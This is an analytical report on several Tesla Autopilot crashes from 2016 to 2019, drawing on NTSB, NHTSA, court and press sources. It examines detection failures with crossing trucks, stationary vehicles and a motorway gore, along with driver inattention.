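NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016. It needed to know, among other things, whether this Tesla had performed worse than it should have or whether no car of the time would have braked. Its track tests of a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 are relevant to that question.

In the rear-end tests, the vehicle ahead was stopped, moving more slowly or braking. The testers ran them with a person driving normally, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these scenarios.

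But neither the Tesla nor the Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic, whether the dummy car drove straight across its path or turned left in front of it, as the Williston truck had done.

NHTSA then surveyed a dozen car makers and several large suppliers to find out whether the industry had advanced since the research project that ended in 2011. Engineers on that project had devised crossing-path tests but could not validate them, because no configuration of the systems they tried responded reliably. None of the companies surveyed indicated that it had designed its AEB to brake for crossing-path collisions in any car up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system was in line with the state of the art.

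This is good evidence on a narrow point. The survey recorded what companies said about their designs, and the track tests compared the Tesla with only one rival, using a dummy the size of a small car. But the survey and test results are consistent, and they give little reason to think Tesla's emergency braking was worse than other companies' in 2016.

But a driver normally steers a car that has ordinary emergency braking. The Williston car was steering itself on a road with junctions and driveways, a use Tesla's manual advised against. A survey about braking can't show whether it was reasonable to let the car do that.

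The manuals also gave drivers different warnings. BMW's manual stated that its cruise control did not slow for cross traffic. NHTSA observed that Tesla's manual was less specific, listing a handful of situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and then warning broadly that the features could fail for many other reasons.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

Banner, 50, was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US 441 shortly after six in the morning. According to the *Preliminary Report* on the crash, the highway had two southbound through lanes, and an earthen median separated them from the northbound side. As at Williston, vehicles could enter and cross the highway from the side.

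Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* gives the timings from the final report. Banner switched on TACC 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that. Both features were therefore on for the last 9.9 seconds, in which the car covered about 300 metres. Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which was not long enough to trigger a warning.

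Meanwhile, a truck with a semitrailer was coming out of a farm driveway on Banner's right. Its driver meant to cross the southbound lanes and turn north. The NTSB found that he slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. He was crossing at about 11 mph when the Tesla, travelling at 69 mph, hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet.

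Levin reported that federal investigators' preliminary findings said Banner apparently did not steer in the last eight seconds before the crash. In their final report, the investigators confirmed that he neither braked nor swerved. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The truck's speed is known, so the time the car had to brake can be estimated better than at Williston. If the point of impact was again about 45 feet behind the front of the truck, the truck entered the Tesla's lane 2.8 seconds before the crash. A car braking at 0.8 g from 69 mph stops in 61 metres. Without braking, the Tesla would cover that distance in 2.0 seconds, so hard braking could have stopped it in time if it had started within 0.8 seconds of the truck entering the lane.

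Suppose instead that the Model 3's TACC could brake at no more than 0.5 g, the limit on the Williston car. If it had started braking the moment the truck entered the lane, the car would have reached the trailer's path at about 22 mph, and the back of the trailer might almost have cleared the lane by then. With a delay of one second, the speed would have been about 45 mph, so the software had very little time in which to start braking.

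### What had changed in three years?

The light was different in the two crashes. The 2019 crash at Delray Beach happened at 6:17 a.m. at the beginning of March, when the sun does not rise in south Florida until about 6:40. *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash* also places it before sunrise. A bright sky therefore cannot explain why the car missed the truck at Delray Beach. It might still have played some part in the 2016 crash at Williston, since two similar crashes can have different causes, but a Tesla can drive under a trailer without it.

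| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S with one forward camera for Autopilot | 2018 Model 3 with eight cameras |
| Light | Clear afternoon, sun high and behind the car | Before sunrise |
| Speed of the car | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Movement of the truck | Turning left from the opposite direction, speed unknown | Crossing from the right at about 11 mph |
| Time since the driver last switched on Autosteer | 6.2 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
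| Images of the truck from the car | None | Forward-facing video |
| Response of the car | None | None |

Investigators had to infer that the truck at Williston was in plain view of the sensors, but at Delray Beach NTSB could see the truck in video from the Tesla's forward-facing camera. The recording shows it moving along the driveway and then across the highway, with nothing hiding it. The camera was working and pointed the right way, so the failure came later, in what the software did with the images.

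Tesla told the NTSB that its vision software had failed to "consistently detect and track" the truck as it crossed, the Associated Press reported. The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck at some moments and lost it at others, which would make this partly a tracking failure.

Software that needs several detections in a row before it brakes can detect a truck repeatedly and still not brake for it. Suppose that the software checks the road ten times a second, detects the truck in a random half of those checks and needs five consecutive detections to brake. In the 2.8 seconds that the truck was in the lane, it would have only about one chance in three of getting them. These numbers are invented, and Tesla did not publish the real ones.

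Even if the car had tracked the trailer steadily, it might not have avoided the crash. Tesla also told the NTSB that it had not designed the Model 3's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. That left Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which brakes more gently, to slow the car.

Banner's car ran new camera software, because Tesla and Mobileye had parted ways in 2016 and Tesla had replaced Mobileye's image recognition with its own. The new software could draw on more cameras but also failed with the side of a trailer. NHTSA had found in 2017 that the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in the Mobileye chip's data. That gap cannot simply be assumed to explain the failure in Banner's car, which used a different program.

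It is less clear what had happened to the radar. Tesla's September 2016 plan to let the radar trigger braking on its own would have suited a case like Williston well, because the camera would no longer have needed to recognise the trailer. But Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would not behave differently at first and would only collect data on the objects their radar detected.

Tesla's explanation of the Delray Beach crash, as NTSB reported it, covers only the vision system and does not show whether the radar could brake the car on its own by 2019. If it could, the radar software must also have failed to treat the trailer as a hazard. If it could not, the change announced after Williston had not given Banner's car that ability.

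Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected both the radar and the camera. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, an online archive of AI failures, he pointed to the radar filters that keep a car from braking for an overpass, and to the need to train camera software on trucks seen from the side. "Essentially, the same incident repeats after three years," he said, and he took this as a sign that Tesla had fixed neither problem. He was judging without the car's data. Tesla's later statements to NTSB support his view of the camera, while his view of the radar remains a reasonable inference from how such systems usually work.

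By 2019 it was also harder to defend the car by comparing it with the rest of the industry. NHTSA's survey covered cars only up to the 2016 model year, so it cannot show that a 2018 Model 3 was still typical. Mobileye had planned to detect vehicles turning across the car's path starting in 2018, and it expected Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, to include this ability in its ratings from 2020. The plan doesn't prove that a working system was available, and a system built for turning cars might have missed a trailer coming out of a driveway, but the industry no longer considered braking for crossing traffic infeasible.

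Even without better detection, Tesla could have prevented both crashes by making Autosteer unavailable on roads with cross traffic. NTSB (2021) complained in a letter to the Department of Transportation that, after the Williston crash, Tesla had continued to let drivers use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. Banner was able to switch Autopilot on a few hundred metres from a farm driveway.

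## Why did Autopilot hit vehicles that were standing still?

Teslas ran into a road sweeper at Handan, a fire truck at Culver City, parked motorcycles on the Tomei Expressway and another fire truck at Cloverdale. A vehicle parked in the lane ought to be easier for a car to deal with than a truck crossing it, because it has no sideways motion and its rear usually faces the approaching car. Tesla had designed automatic emergency braking (AEB) for front-to-rear collisions, and in NHTSA's 2016 track tests the Model S avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, which included a stopped vehicle.

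The Culver City crash is the best one to examine for the cause because it has by far the most complete data. Unlike the other crashes, which were all fatal, it injured nobody.

### The last 15 seconds at Culver City

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 47-year-old man was commuting to Los Angeles in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. His 2014 Model S had version 1 of the Autopilot hardware. About 25 minutes earlier, a collision had occurred on the other side of the freeway. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), a police car had stopped on the left shoulder, and a fire truck was parked ahead of it, at an angle in the carpool lane. Both had their emergency lights on.

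The traffic was heavy and slow. The NTSB reconstructed the car's movements from data that Tesla downloaded after the crash. Between 15 and 8 seconds before impact, the Tesla sped up from 9 to 18 mph behind a vehicle 30 to 46 feet (9 to 14 metres) ahead. From 7 to 4 seconds before impact, it held 21 mph behind a different vehicle, which the driver remembered as a large SUV or a pickup. That vehicle was slowing down, and the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet (45 to 33 metres). The cut-out came 3 to 4 seconds before impact, when the vehicle ahead moved into the lane on the right to go around the fire truck.

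Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) now detected no vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed. That speed was 80 mph, 15 mph over the limit, although the driver told investigators he had set it to 65. In about three seconds the car went from 21 to 31 mph. The car detected a stationary object in its path and sounded the forward collision warning (FCW) only 0.49 seconds before the impact. AEB did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

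### How late was the warning?

When the warning sounded, the car was travelling at about 29 mph and was about 6.6 metres from the truck. A car braking hard, at 0.8 g, needs about 11 metres to stop from that speed. Even a driver who braked instantly would have hit the truck, and people need a second or more to react.

AEB could still have made the crash less severe. Braking at 0.8 g over those last 6.6 metres would have reduced the impact speed from 31 mph to about 18 mph and the impact energy by nearly two-thirds. The NTSB did not establish why AEB stayed inactive. AEB needed both the camera and the radar to detect the truck, and the back of a fire truck parked at an angle may have been hard to classify, but investigators had no camera data to check this.

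The figures in the table are calculated backwards from the warning to the cut-out, using NTSB's speeds and assuming that the car accelerated steadily over the last three seconds. The 0.5 g column is for braking at TACC's limit.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to the truck | Needed to stop at 0.5 g | Needed to stop at 0.8 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s (earliest time for the cut-out) | 21 mph | 44 m | 9 m | 6 m |
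| 3 s (latest time for the cut-out) | 21 mph | 35 m | 9 m | 6 m |
| 1.2 s | 27 mph | 15 m | 15 m | 9 m |
| 0.8 s | 28 mph | 10 m | 16 m | 10 m |
| 0.49 s (warning) | 29 mph | 6.6 m | 17 m | 11 m |

If the car had begun to brake at the cut-out, TACC alone could have stopped it with at least 25 metres to spare. TACC could have waited until 1.2 seconds before the impact and still stopped the car in time, and emergency braking could have waited until 0.8 seconds before. The software detected the truck about 0.7 seconds too late for TACC and about 0.3 seconds too late for emergency braking. In practice the margins were slightly worse, because brakes take a moment to build up force.

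The acceleration mattered too. If the car had stayed at 21 mph and detected the truck from the same 6.6 metres, hard braking would have stopped the car about a metre short of the truck. Speeding up to 31 mph more than doubled the car's kinetic energy.

### Hidden at first, then in plain view

Until the lead vehicle moved over, it blocked the Tesla's view of the fire truck, and better recognition software in the camera would have done little about that. But the blocked view does not explain why the system took another 2.5 to 3.5 seconds to detect the truck after the lead vehicle had moved out of the way.

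The Tesla at Culver City was moving slowly and had a generous gap. It was travelling at 21 mph when the lead vehicle was 33 metres, or about 3.5 seconds, ahead, and TACC needed only 9 metres to stop. By contrast, a cut-out at motorway speed leaves a system very little time to respond. At 70 mph, a 3.5-second gap is about 110 metres, barely more than the 100 metres TACC needs to stop.

The late detection was therefore the more important cause. The truck had been hidden until the cut-out, but ordinary braking by TACC would still have prevented the crash if the software had recognised the truck within about a second and a half.

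It is harder to say why detection took so long. One likely reason is that the fire truck was stationary the whole time the car could sense it, so its radar echo resembled those of the signs and barriers that the software had to ignore to avoid false braking. Adaptive cruise control handles stop-and-go traffic largely because it is already tracking the vehicle ahead when that vehicle stops. The camera may also have been slow to classify the truck, and the lead vehicle, which moved aside gradually, may have hidden part of it for some of those seconds. Without camera images, nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

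### What the driver was doing

The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with a hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. He noticed the large vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire truck. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. His phone records showed no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash but could not show whether he was using an app.

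Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. It did not detect them at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. The software gave no alert during those minutes because, at speeds between 8 and 25 mph, it waited ten minutes before warning a driver to hold the wheel. The version of Autopilot in use when the NTSB published its findings waited two minutes. Tesla replied to the findings by saying that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings, and that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance (Fortune, 2019).

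An attentive driver would have had a fair chance of avoiding the crash. The truck came into view at least three seconds before the impact, and a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have had to notice it about 2.3 seconds before. The slowing traffic and the flashing lights gave some warning even earlier. The NTSB named as part of the probable cause the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and Autopilot's design, which had let him disengage from driving.

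### Handan, 20 January 2016

Gao Yaning, 23, died at the scene when the Model S he was driving hit the back of a road sweeper on an expressway in Hebei province. According to a list of Autopilot crashes in Oregon State Legislature records, the Tesla was following a car in the far left lane, the car moved right to avoid the sweeper (a "cut-out"), and the Tesla continued without slowing. The list was printed from Wikipedia, so it is not strong evidence. Dashboard camera footage reportedly showed the sweeper standing still on the left side of the road, only partly in the lane.

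If that account is right, the software had to detect the sweeper and also judge that a vehicle mostly outside the lane still stuck out far enough to be hit.

The evidence that Autopilot was on remains second-hand. Fortune (2016) reported that the family believed it was on, and a lawyer later claimed that Tesla had admitted this. According to a report on that claim in the AI Incident Database, Tesla called the accident investigation report incomplete and was waiting for final results. Traffic police had found Gao mainly liable.

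The wrecked car could not transmit its logs, but investigators might have read data from it directly if its memory had survived. The published accounts include no log and do not establish whether the camera or the radar detected the sweeper, whether a warning sounded, or whether the car accelerated after the lane ahead appeared to clear, as happened in Culver City.

### The Tomei Expressway, 29 April 2018

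On a Sunday afternoon near Tokyo, a van braked for a traffic jam and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. His friend Yoshihiro Umeda, 44, stopped his own motorcycle and helped him to a safer place. A few minutes later a Model X hit Umeda's parked motorcycle, which flew into the air and knocked him down. The car then ran over him and stopped against the van.

The best evidence comes from the driver's criminal trial in Yokohama. *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* (Imai, 2021), a law journal article on criminal liability for automated-car crashes, sets out the court's findings. The car's lane-keeping and cruise control were running but did not detect the vehicles stopped ahead. The car was moving at 13.1 km/h (8 mph) when it was 45.6 metres from the motorcycle, and at 27.8 km/h (17 mph) when it was 27.5 metres away. It was still accelerating at 19 metres and reached a top speed of 38.1 km/h (24 mph).

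These figures look very similar to those from Culver City. If the car accelerated steadily, it would have taken about three seconds to go from 45.6 to 27.5 metres away, and it hit the motorcycle about three seconds later. This means it was within 46 metres of the stopped vehicles for roughly six seconds. Even from the highest speed it reached, it could have stopped in about 11 metres at 0.5 g, so it had enough room to brake.

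Umeda's family alleged in a California lawsuit that this crash also involved a cut-out. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Autopilot Blamed in Lawsuit for Fatal Accident in Japan* (2020), the complaint stated that a vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the group and that the Tesla then accelerated. Imai's summary of the judgment mentions no such vehicle. The recorded speeds fit the family's version, because a car moving at 8 mph on an expressway was probably following slow traffic, and TACC speeds up when it no longer detects a vehicle ahead. But this is an inference, and a car that lost track of the stopped vehicles might have behaved the same way.

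The defence argued that the system had suddenly stopped detecting anything in front of it, and that this malfunction was the decisive cause of the crash. The court accepted that the system had done something its makers did not intend, and that the crash might have been less serious if the car had not accelerated. But it did not need to find out why the system had done this, because it held that the driver, who had dozed off, could have foreseen the collision and braked in time if he had been awake and watching the road.

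Imai objects to this reasoning. He argues that once the court had accepted that the car's behaviour might have caused the death, it should have compared the probability of that cause with the probability that the driver's sleep was to blame. He illustrates the method with invented probabilities, so his calculations do not show which cause was more likely. His objection does show that the trial left open why the system failed to detect a van, several motorcycles and the people around them.

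Parked motorcycles are narrow and don't look much like the backs of cars, and people reflect radar weakly. Neither fact explains why the system missed the van, unless something in front was hiding it. It is also unclear which hardware the car had, because it was a 2016 model and Tesla switched from version 1 to version 2.0 in October 2016.

The car's log may explain the crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss on Grounds of Forum Non Conveniens*, Tesla did not dispute that either side could already obtain the log. But the American courts never examined the alleged defects, because they decided the case should be heard in Japan.

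### Cloverdale, 29 December 2019

Derrick Monet, 25, and his wife Jenna, 23, were driving from Arizona to Maryland in a 2019 Model 3. At about 8:11 a.m. on Interstate 70 in Indiana, the car hit the back of a fire truck responding to an earlier accident. The truck was standing in the passing lane with its emergency lights on, according to *Tesla Model 3 Driver Sues in Death of Wife in Indiana Crash*, a news report on the later lawsuit. Jenna Monet died, and her husband suffered several fractures.

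NHTSA opened a special crash investigation within weeks. It later included the Cloverdale crash in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the opening document of its inquiry into crashes with emergency vehicles. It described all eleven cars on the list as "confirmed to have been engaged in either Autopilot or Traffic Aware Cruise Control". The Cloverdale car was therefore controlling its own speed, but this wording alone doesn't establish whether Autosteer was also on.

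Much less is public about what the car detected. NHTSA's follow-up, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), covers sixteen such crashes and reports that a collision warning sounded just before impact in most of them and that AEB acted in about half. It does not break these results down by crash, so it does not show whether either happened at Cloverdale.

The published accounts also don't establish whether the Tesla was following another vehicle. If the lane ahead was empty, nothing hid the fire truck, and the crash was purely a missed detection at highway speed. If a vehicle had just moved out of the way, the crash was more like the one in Culver City. A low sun could also have interfered with the camera if the sky was clear, since the crash happened within minutes of sunrise and the car was heading roughly east.

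The *Original Complaint for Damages for Personal Injury and Wrongful Death* (2021), by Monet's lawyers, Sanguinetti, Goldstein and Judge, quotes Tesla's October 2016 advertising, which promised that the radar in its new cars could see through rain, fog, dust "and even the car ahead". Radar can sometimes detect what is beyond the car ahead, because part of the signal passes underneath that car and reflects off whatever is there. If Monet's car had that ability, a vehicle ahead of it would have been less of an excuse for a late response. But the car could still fail to respond if its software discarded the echo as a harmless stationary object.

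The complaint alleges that Monet had used Autopilot on long freeway trips without incident, which led him to trust it. The Culver City driver similarly told NTSB that he found the system reliable.

Newer hardware did not help owners of older cars. In February 2023 a 2014 Model S, the same model year as the Culver City car, hit a fire truck parked across the lanes of a California interstate. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that Autopilot was on and that the driver died.

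### What Tesla had warned drivers about

Tesla warned of the cut-out in the Model S owner's manual, saying that TACC "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and a stationary one is there instead. This warning makes it hard to argue that the company did not know of the weakness.

There was good reason for the warning to single out high speeds, because at 0.5 g a car needs about 51 metres to stop from 50 mph, more than five times what it needs from 21 mph. But the cars at Culver City and on the Tomei Expressway never exceeded about 31 mph in the seconds before they crashed. The word "especially" does not exclude such cases, but a driver who read the warning could easily have concluded that relying on TACC in slow traffic was fairly safe.

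The Culver City driver had bought the car second-hand about six months before the crash. A salesman at a Tesla dealership had shown him how to use Autopilot, but he had not read the manual he was given. He liked to use the system in carpool lanes because he expected few lane changes there, but another driver's lane change exposed the fire truck.

The Yokohama court found that Tesla's messages were not entirely consistent. The Model X manual told drivers to watch the road at all times, and the driver knew that he was responsible for preventing accidents. But Imai reports that an explanation in Tesla's internal training material could be read to mean that the system would stop the car in a traffic jam. The system often did stop behind vehicles it was already following. A driver who had seen this many times had little reason to suspect that stopping for a vehicle already standing still was a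 different problem for the software.

### Did other makers' cars have the same weakness?

Other carmakers' systems also had trouble with stationary vehicles, at least to some extent. In 2018 the crash-test programme Euro NCAP tested driver assistance in ten cars, from Audi, BMW, DS, Ford, Hyundai, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Toyota and Volvo. Its preliminary evaluation of adaptive cruise control included cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. Euro NCAP found these challenging because the system has to detect the vehicle very quickly. Automatic emergency braking had difficulty with stationary vehicles even without a cut-out. The NTSB's Culver City brief cites these tests and reports that several models performed inadequately.

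The brief does not name those models, so it does not show whether the Tesla did better or worse than the others. The cut-out was also not yet part of Euro NCAP's validated standard tests. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem was unique to Tesla's software. To argue that Tesla had known of the danger for years, Monet's lawyers quote a 2018 article that calls stopping for stationary objects "a particularly difficult problem for Autopilot and other vision-based systems". The quotation also helps Tesla, because it describes a limit that other companies had not overcome.

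The same weakness in detection can be more dangerous in one car than in another. If the car keeps the driver watching the road, the driver will usually brake for a fire truck that the software misses. In the Culver City crash, the car was moving slowly in a carpool lane, the driver's favourite place to use Autopilot, and the software allowed him to keep his hands off the wheel for ten minutes.

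## Why did Autopilot steer into a motorway barrier in Mountain View?

In Mountain View, California, Autosteer took a Tesla out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier, and the car then sped up and hit the barrier without braking. In the Florida crashes and the collisions with parked vehicles, by contrast, the obstacle crossed the Tesla's path or was already in it.

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work in a 2017 Model X, heading south on US Highway 101. He was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. The lane to his left was also a carpool lane, but it led to a left exit for State Route 85. Where the two lanes parted, white lines enclosed a widening triangle of pavement, which highway engineers call a gore. A concrete barrier stood at its far end, behind a crash cushion that another car had crushed eleven days earlier.

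### The last ten seconds

The car's computer was badly damaged, but driving data survived on a memory card. The table follows the account of those data in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), an engineering news report on the NTSB's findings. The two distances marked "about" are interpolated from the others.

| Time before impact | Distance to the cushion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | The Tesla followed another vehicle about 25 m ahead |
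| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autosteer steered left towards the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| 5 s | About 145 m | The software lost its lane lines and began to follow lines to the left |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | TACC no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and the car accelerated from 61.9 mph |
| 3.5 s | About 103 m | The car was near the middle of the gore, tracking the lines on both sides of it |
| 0 s | 0 m | Impact at 70.8 mph |

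The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018), had put the car's first movement to the left at seven seconds before impact.

The car accelerated for the same reason as at Culver City. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) was set to 75 mph, 10 mph over the limit, and only the slower vehicle ahead was holding the car back. At Culver City the vehicle ahead changed lanes, but here the Tesla moved, so the other vehicle probably continued along the carpool lane and out of the path that TACC was checking. The car accelerated at only about a tenth of a g, but it hit the cushion with 31% more kinetic energy than it had when the acceleration began.

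### How the software took the gore for a lane

A lane-keeping system finds the painted line on each side of the car, estimates where the lane runs and steers for the middle. At an exit, the single line between two lanes splits into two lines that spread apart, one along the edge of the exit lane and the other along the edge of the lane that goes straight on. Huang's car had to stay to the right of both lines.

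Suppose the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the software mistakes the exit lane's line for the lane's left boundary. The lane it measures widens as that line diverges from the true left line. When the two lines are 2 metres apart, the middle of the measured lane is 1 metre too far left. When they are 3.7 metres apart, the middle lies on the true left line. If the software then takes the true left line as its right boundary, it detects the gore as a complete lane with a clear white line on each side.

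The recorded data fit this explanation fairly well. The software followed lines to the left, and about a second and a half later it registered a line on its right with high confidence. Autosteer had begun to turn left almost a second before the software lost its original lines, which suggests that the software may already have misjudged one of them.

Why the car followed the wrong line is less certain. Investigators drove the route two days after the crash, and ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020) reports that the left lane line faded there and that the car had followed a bolder one. NTSB staff told the board that they could not pinpoint the reason, but thought it was probably a combination of worn lines, the vehicle ahead and bright sunshine affecting the cameras. That vehicle was 25 metres ahead, less than a second's travel, and would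 have hidden much of the paint beyond it. Tesla had disclosed that the following distance was set to the minimum, according to ABC30's *Tesla says autopilot was on during deadly Mountain View crash* (2018). Video might have shown the reason, but The Almanac reports that investigators could not recover any from the wrecked computer.

The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) reports that the board's formal finding attributed the car's movement out of its lane to limits in the software that processed images for Autopilot's vision system. Worn lane paint is common, so a system that drivers use on motorways has to cope with it or hand back control in time.

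Other owners soon reproduced the error. Electrek (2018) reported that one drove past the same barrier on Autopilot and filmed his car confusing the lanes, much as another owner's had at a similar spot in Chicago. The error began further from the barrier in Mountain View than in Chicago, which gave the driver more time to correct it. Shantanu Joshi, who commuted along Huang's route, also recorded his Tesla swerving towards the divider, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla crash in September showed similarities to fatal Mountain View accident*. These were amateur tests, and the cars may have had different software from Huang's, but they make a one-off malfunction in his car unlikely.

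KTVU's *Tesla points finger at missing highway barrier on U.S. Highway 101* quotes Tesla's first post on the crash, which stated that owners had driven that stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident the company knew of. But an accident count would not include any times when Autopilot veered towards the barrier and the driver steered back safely.

### Why the car did not brake

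Once the car was in the gore, the barrier lay straight ahead. Neither forward collision warning (FCW) nor automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated. The NTSB found that these systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator", or cushion. NHTSA did not require them to detect it, and federal tests covered a limited set of cases, such as rear-end collisions at up to about 45 mph.

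A crushed crash cushion doesn't look like the back of a vehicle, so the camera software may not have recognised it. The radar software may also have discarded the cushion's echo as harmless roadside metal. The published findings don't distinguish between these two possible causes.

The car had enough room to stop. When TACC lost the vehicle ahead, the car was 114 metres from the cushion, travelling at 62 mph. It needed about 78 metres to stop at 0.5 g, TACC's limit in the Williston car, or 49 metres at 0.8 g. Even allowing for its acceleration, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking moderately within about one second, or hard within about two.

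After the crash, Tesla changed the software in ways that addressed both failures. According to Wagman, one update improved the recognition of poor and faded lane markings. Another added a "Driveable Space" function, which used the cameras without the radar to work out how far the clear road extended. As the car approached the end of that space, it would sound a chime and brake as hard as it could, whether or not the software had identified the obstacle.

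The function gave at most 2.5 seconds' warning. A car at 71 mph travels 79 metres in that time and needs 64 metres to stop when braking at 0.8 g, so in the best case the function could have stopped Huang's car. Tesla described a more modest purpose, which was to alert the driver and reduce the severity of a crash.

### What the driver was doing

According to the preliminary report, the car gave Huang two visual alerts and one audible alert during the last stretch on Autopilot, which lasted almost 19 minutes. All three came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and none concerned the barrier or the change of course. Tesla's public statements, however, gave the impression that the car had kept warning him. The company wrote that he had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning earlier in the drive" (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

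The car failed to detect the driver's hands for 34.4% of that stretch, about six and a half minutes. In the last minute it detected them three times, for a total of 34 seconds, but not in the final six seconds. By the standard of the car's monitor, he was taking part in the driving until shortly before the car left its lane. Tesla later added faster alerts for when the car detected neither hands on the wheel nor a valid lane line.

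An attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Tesla said the driver had an unobstructed view of the barrier for five seconds and 150 metres. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) still detected a vehicle ahead for the first second, so the view may not have been completely clear. Four seconds would still have been enough, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react needed only about another second to steer back towards the lane.

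The NTSB concluded that Huang did not react because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Logs recovered with Apple's help show that a strategy game, *Three Kingdoms*, was active during the trip. TweakTown's *Tesla owner who died in horrific car crash was playing mobile games* describes two log entries, from 21 and 17 minutes before the crash. Investigators noted that most players hold the phone in both hands. But according to CDRinfo's *NTSB Says Driver in 2018 Tesla Crash Had Previously Reported an 'Autopilot'* (2020), they wrote that the logs could not show whether Huang was holding his phone or how much he was interacting with the game when he crashed.

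The board was therefore right to say "likely". Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, went further at the hearing and said that playing video games was "precisely what we found that this driver was doing". The driver's hands were detected on the wheel during the last minute, which makes continuous two-handed play improbable but doesn't show what he was doing in the last six seconds.

Before Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in 2024, it obtained a sworn statement from James Harding, an Apple engineering manager who had analysed data from the phone (Graf, 2024, *Family of Apple engineer killed in EV crash*). Harding said the data suggested "possible user interaction, which might be a screen touch or button press". The family's lawyers replied that an open app did not prove that Huang was playing, and Harding's cautious wording is consistent with both positions.

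### Earlier trouble at the same spot

Huang's family told investigators that the car had steered towards the gore many times before, and that he had needed to take over to stay in his lane. He had complained about it to his wife and brother. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) describes how the NTSB checked this against the car's data from his trips to work over 15 days. It found one similar incident, on 27 February. Autosteer turned the steering wheel six degrees towards the gore, and two seconds later the wheel moved back 1.3 degrees. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel that time.

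This confirms the problem was real, but one incident in 15 days is fewer than the family's account suggests. It is also unclear whether Tesla could have learned of the problem from Huang. He took the car to a service centre two weeks before the crash, but the complaint on record was that the navigation system was keeping his cruise control from working. The adviser did not recall any mention of the gore, according to Palo Alto Online (2020).

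Tesla argued from this history that Huang knew Autopilot was unreliable at that exact place and used it there anyway. The family's lawyer answered that Huang was using it where Tesla had told customers it was safe. The lawyer had a point, because US-101 is a limited-access highway, the kind of road for which Tesla designed Autosteer. Restricting Autosteer to such roads would therefore not have saved Huang.

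Huang looked away at a place he knew to be dangerous. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency with a system that "almost kind of always works, except when it doesn't" (Beene and Levin, 2020, *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*). If Autopilot had passed the barrier correctly on most mornings, Huang's own experience would have given him mixed evidence about the risk.

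### The crushed crash cushion

The cushion was meant to telescope when a car hit it, with a hydraulic cylinder slowing the car over a longer distance. A car that stops from 71 mph within 1 metre, roughly the length by which its front can crumple, decelerates at an average of about 51 g. If a cushion extends the distance to 5 metres, the average falls to about 10 g.

On the night of 12 March, a Toyota Prius had entered the same gore and hit the cushion, then in working order, at more than 75 mph. The 31-year-old driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the inner layer of the aorta, according to the NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019). Huang hit the collapsed cushion at a lower speed and died of blunt-force injuries. The NTSB concluded that he would probably have lived if the cushion had been working.

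The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not tell Caltrans, the state transportation department, about the damage. Two Caltrans workers noticed it on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade. He had no spare cushion at his depot. The crew was busy with storm patrols for the next two days and off work on 23 March. Caltrans installed a new cushion on 26 March, three days after Huang's death. Its rules called for repair within a week.

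Drivers had hit the cushion at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in the district. One of those drivers died in November 2015, when the cushion had been out of order for more than 45 days. Another vehicle struck it in May 2018. The NTSB's account does not give the causes of the earlier collisions, but the collisions suggest that people also misjudged this exit. This does not excuse the software's error, since Tesla could have expected difficult exits on the highways it had designed Autosteer for.

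### Tesla's removal from the investigation

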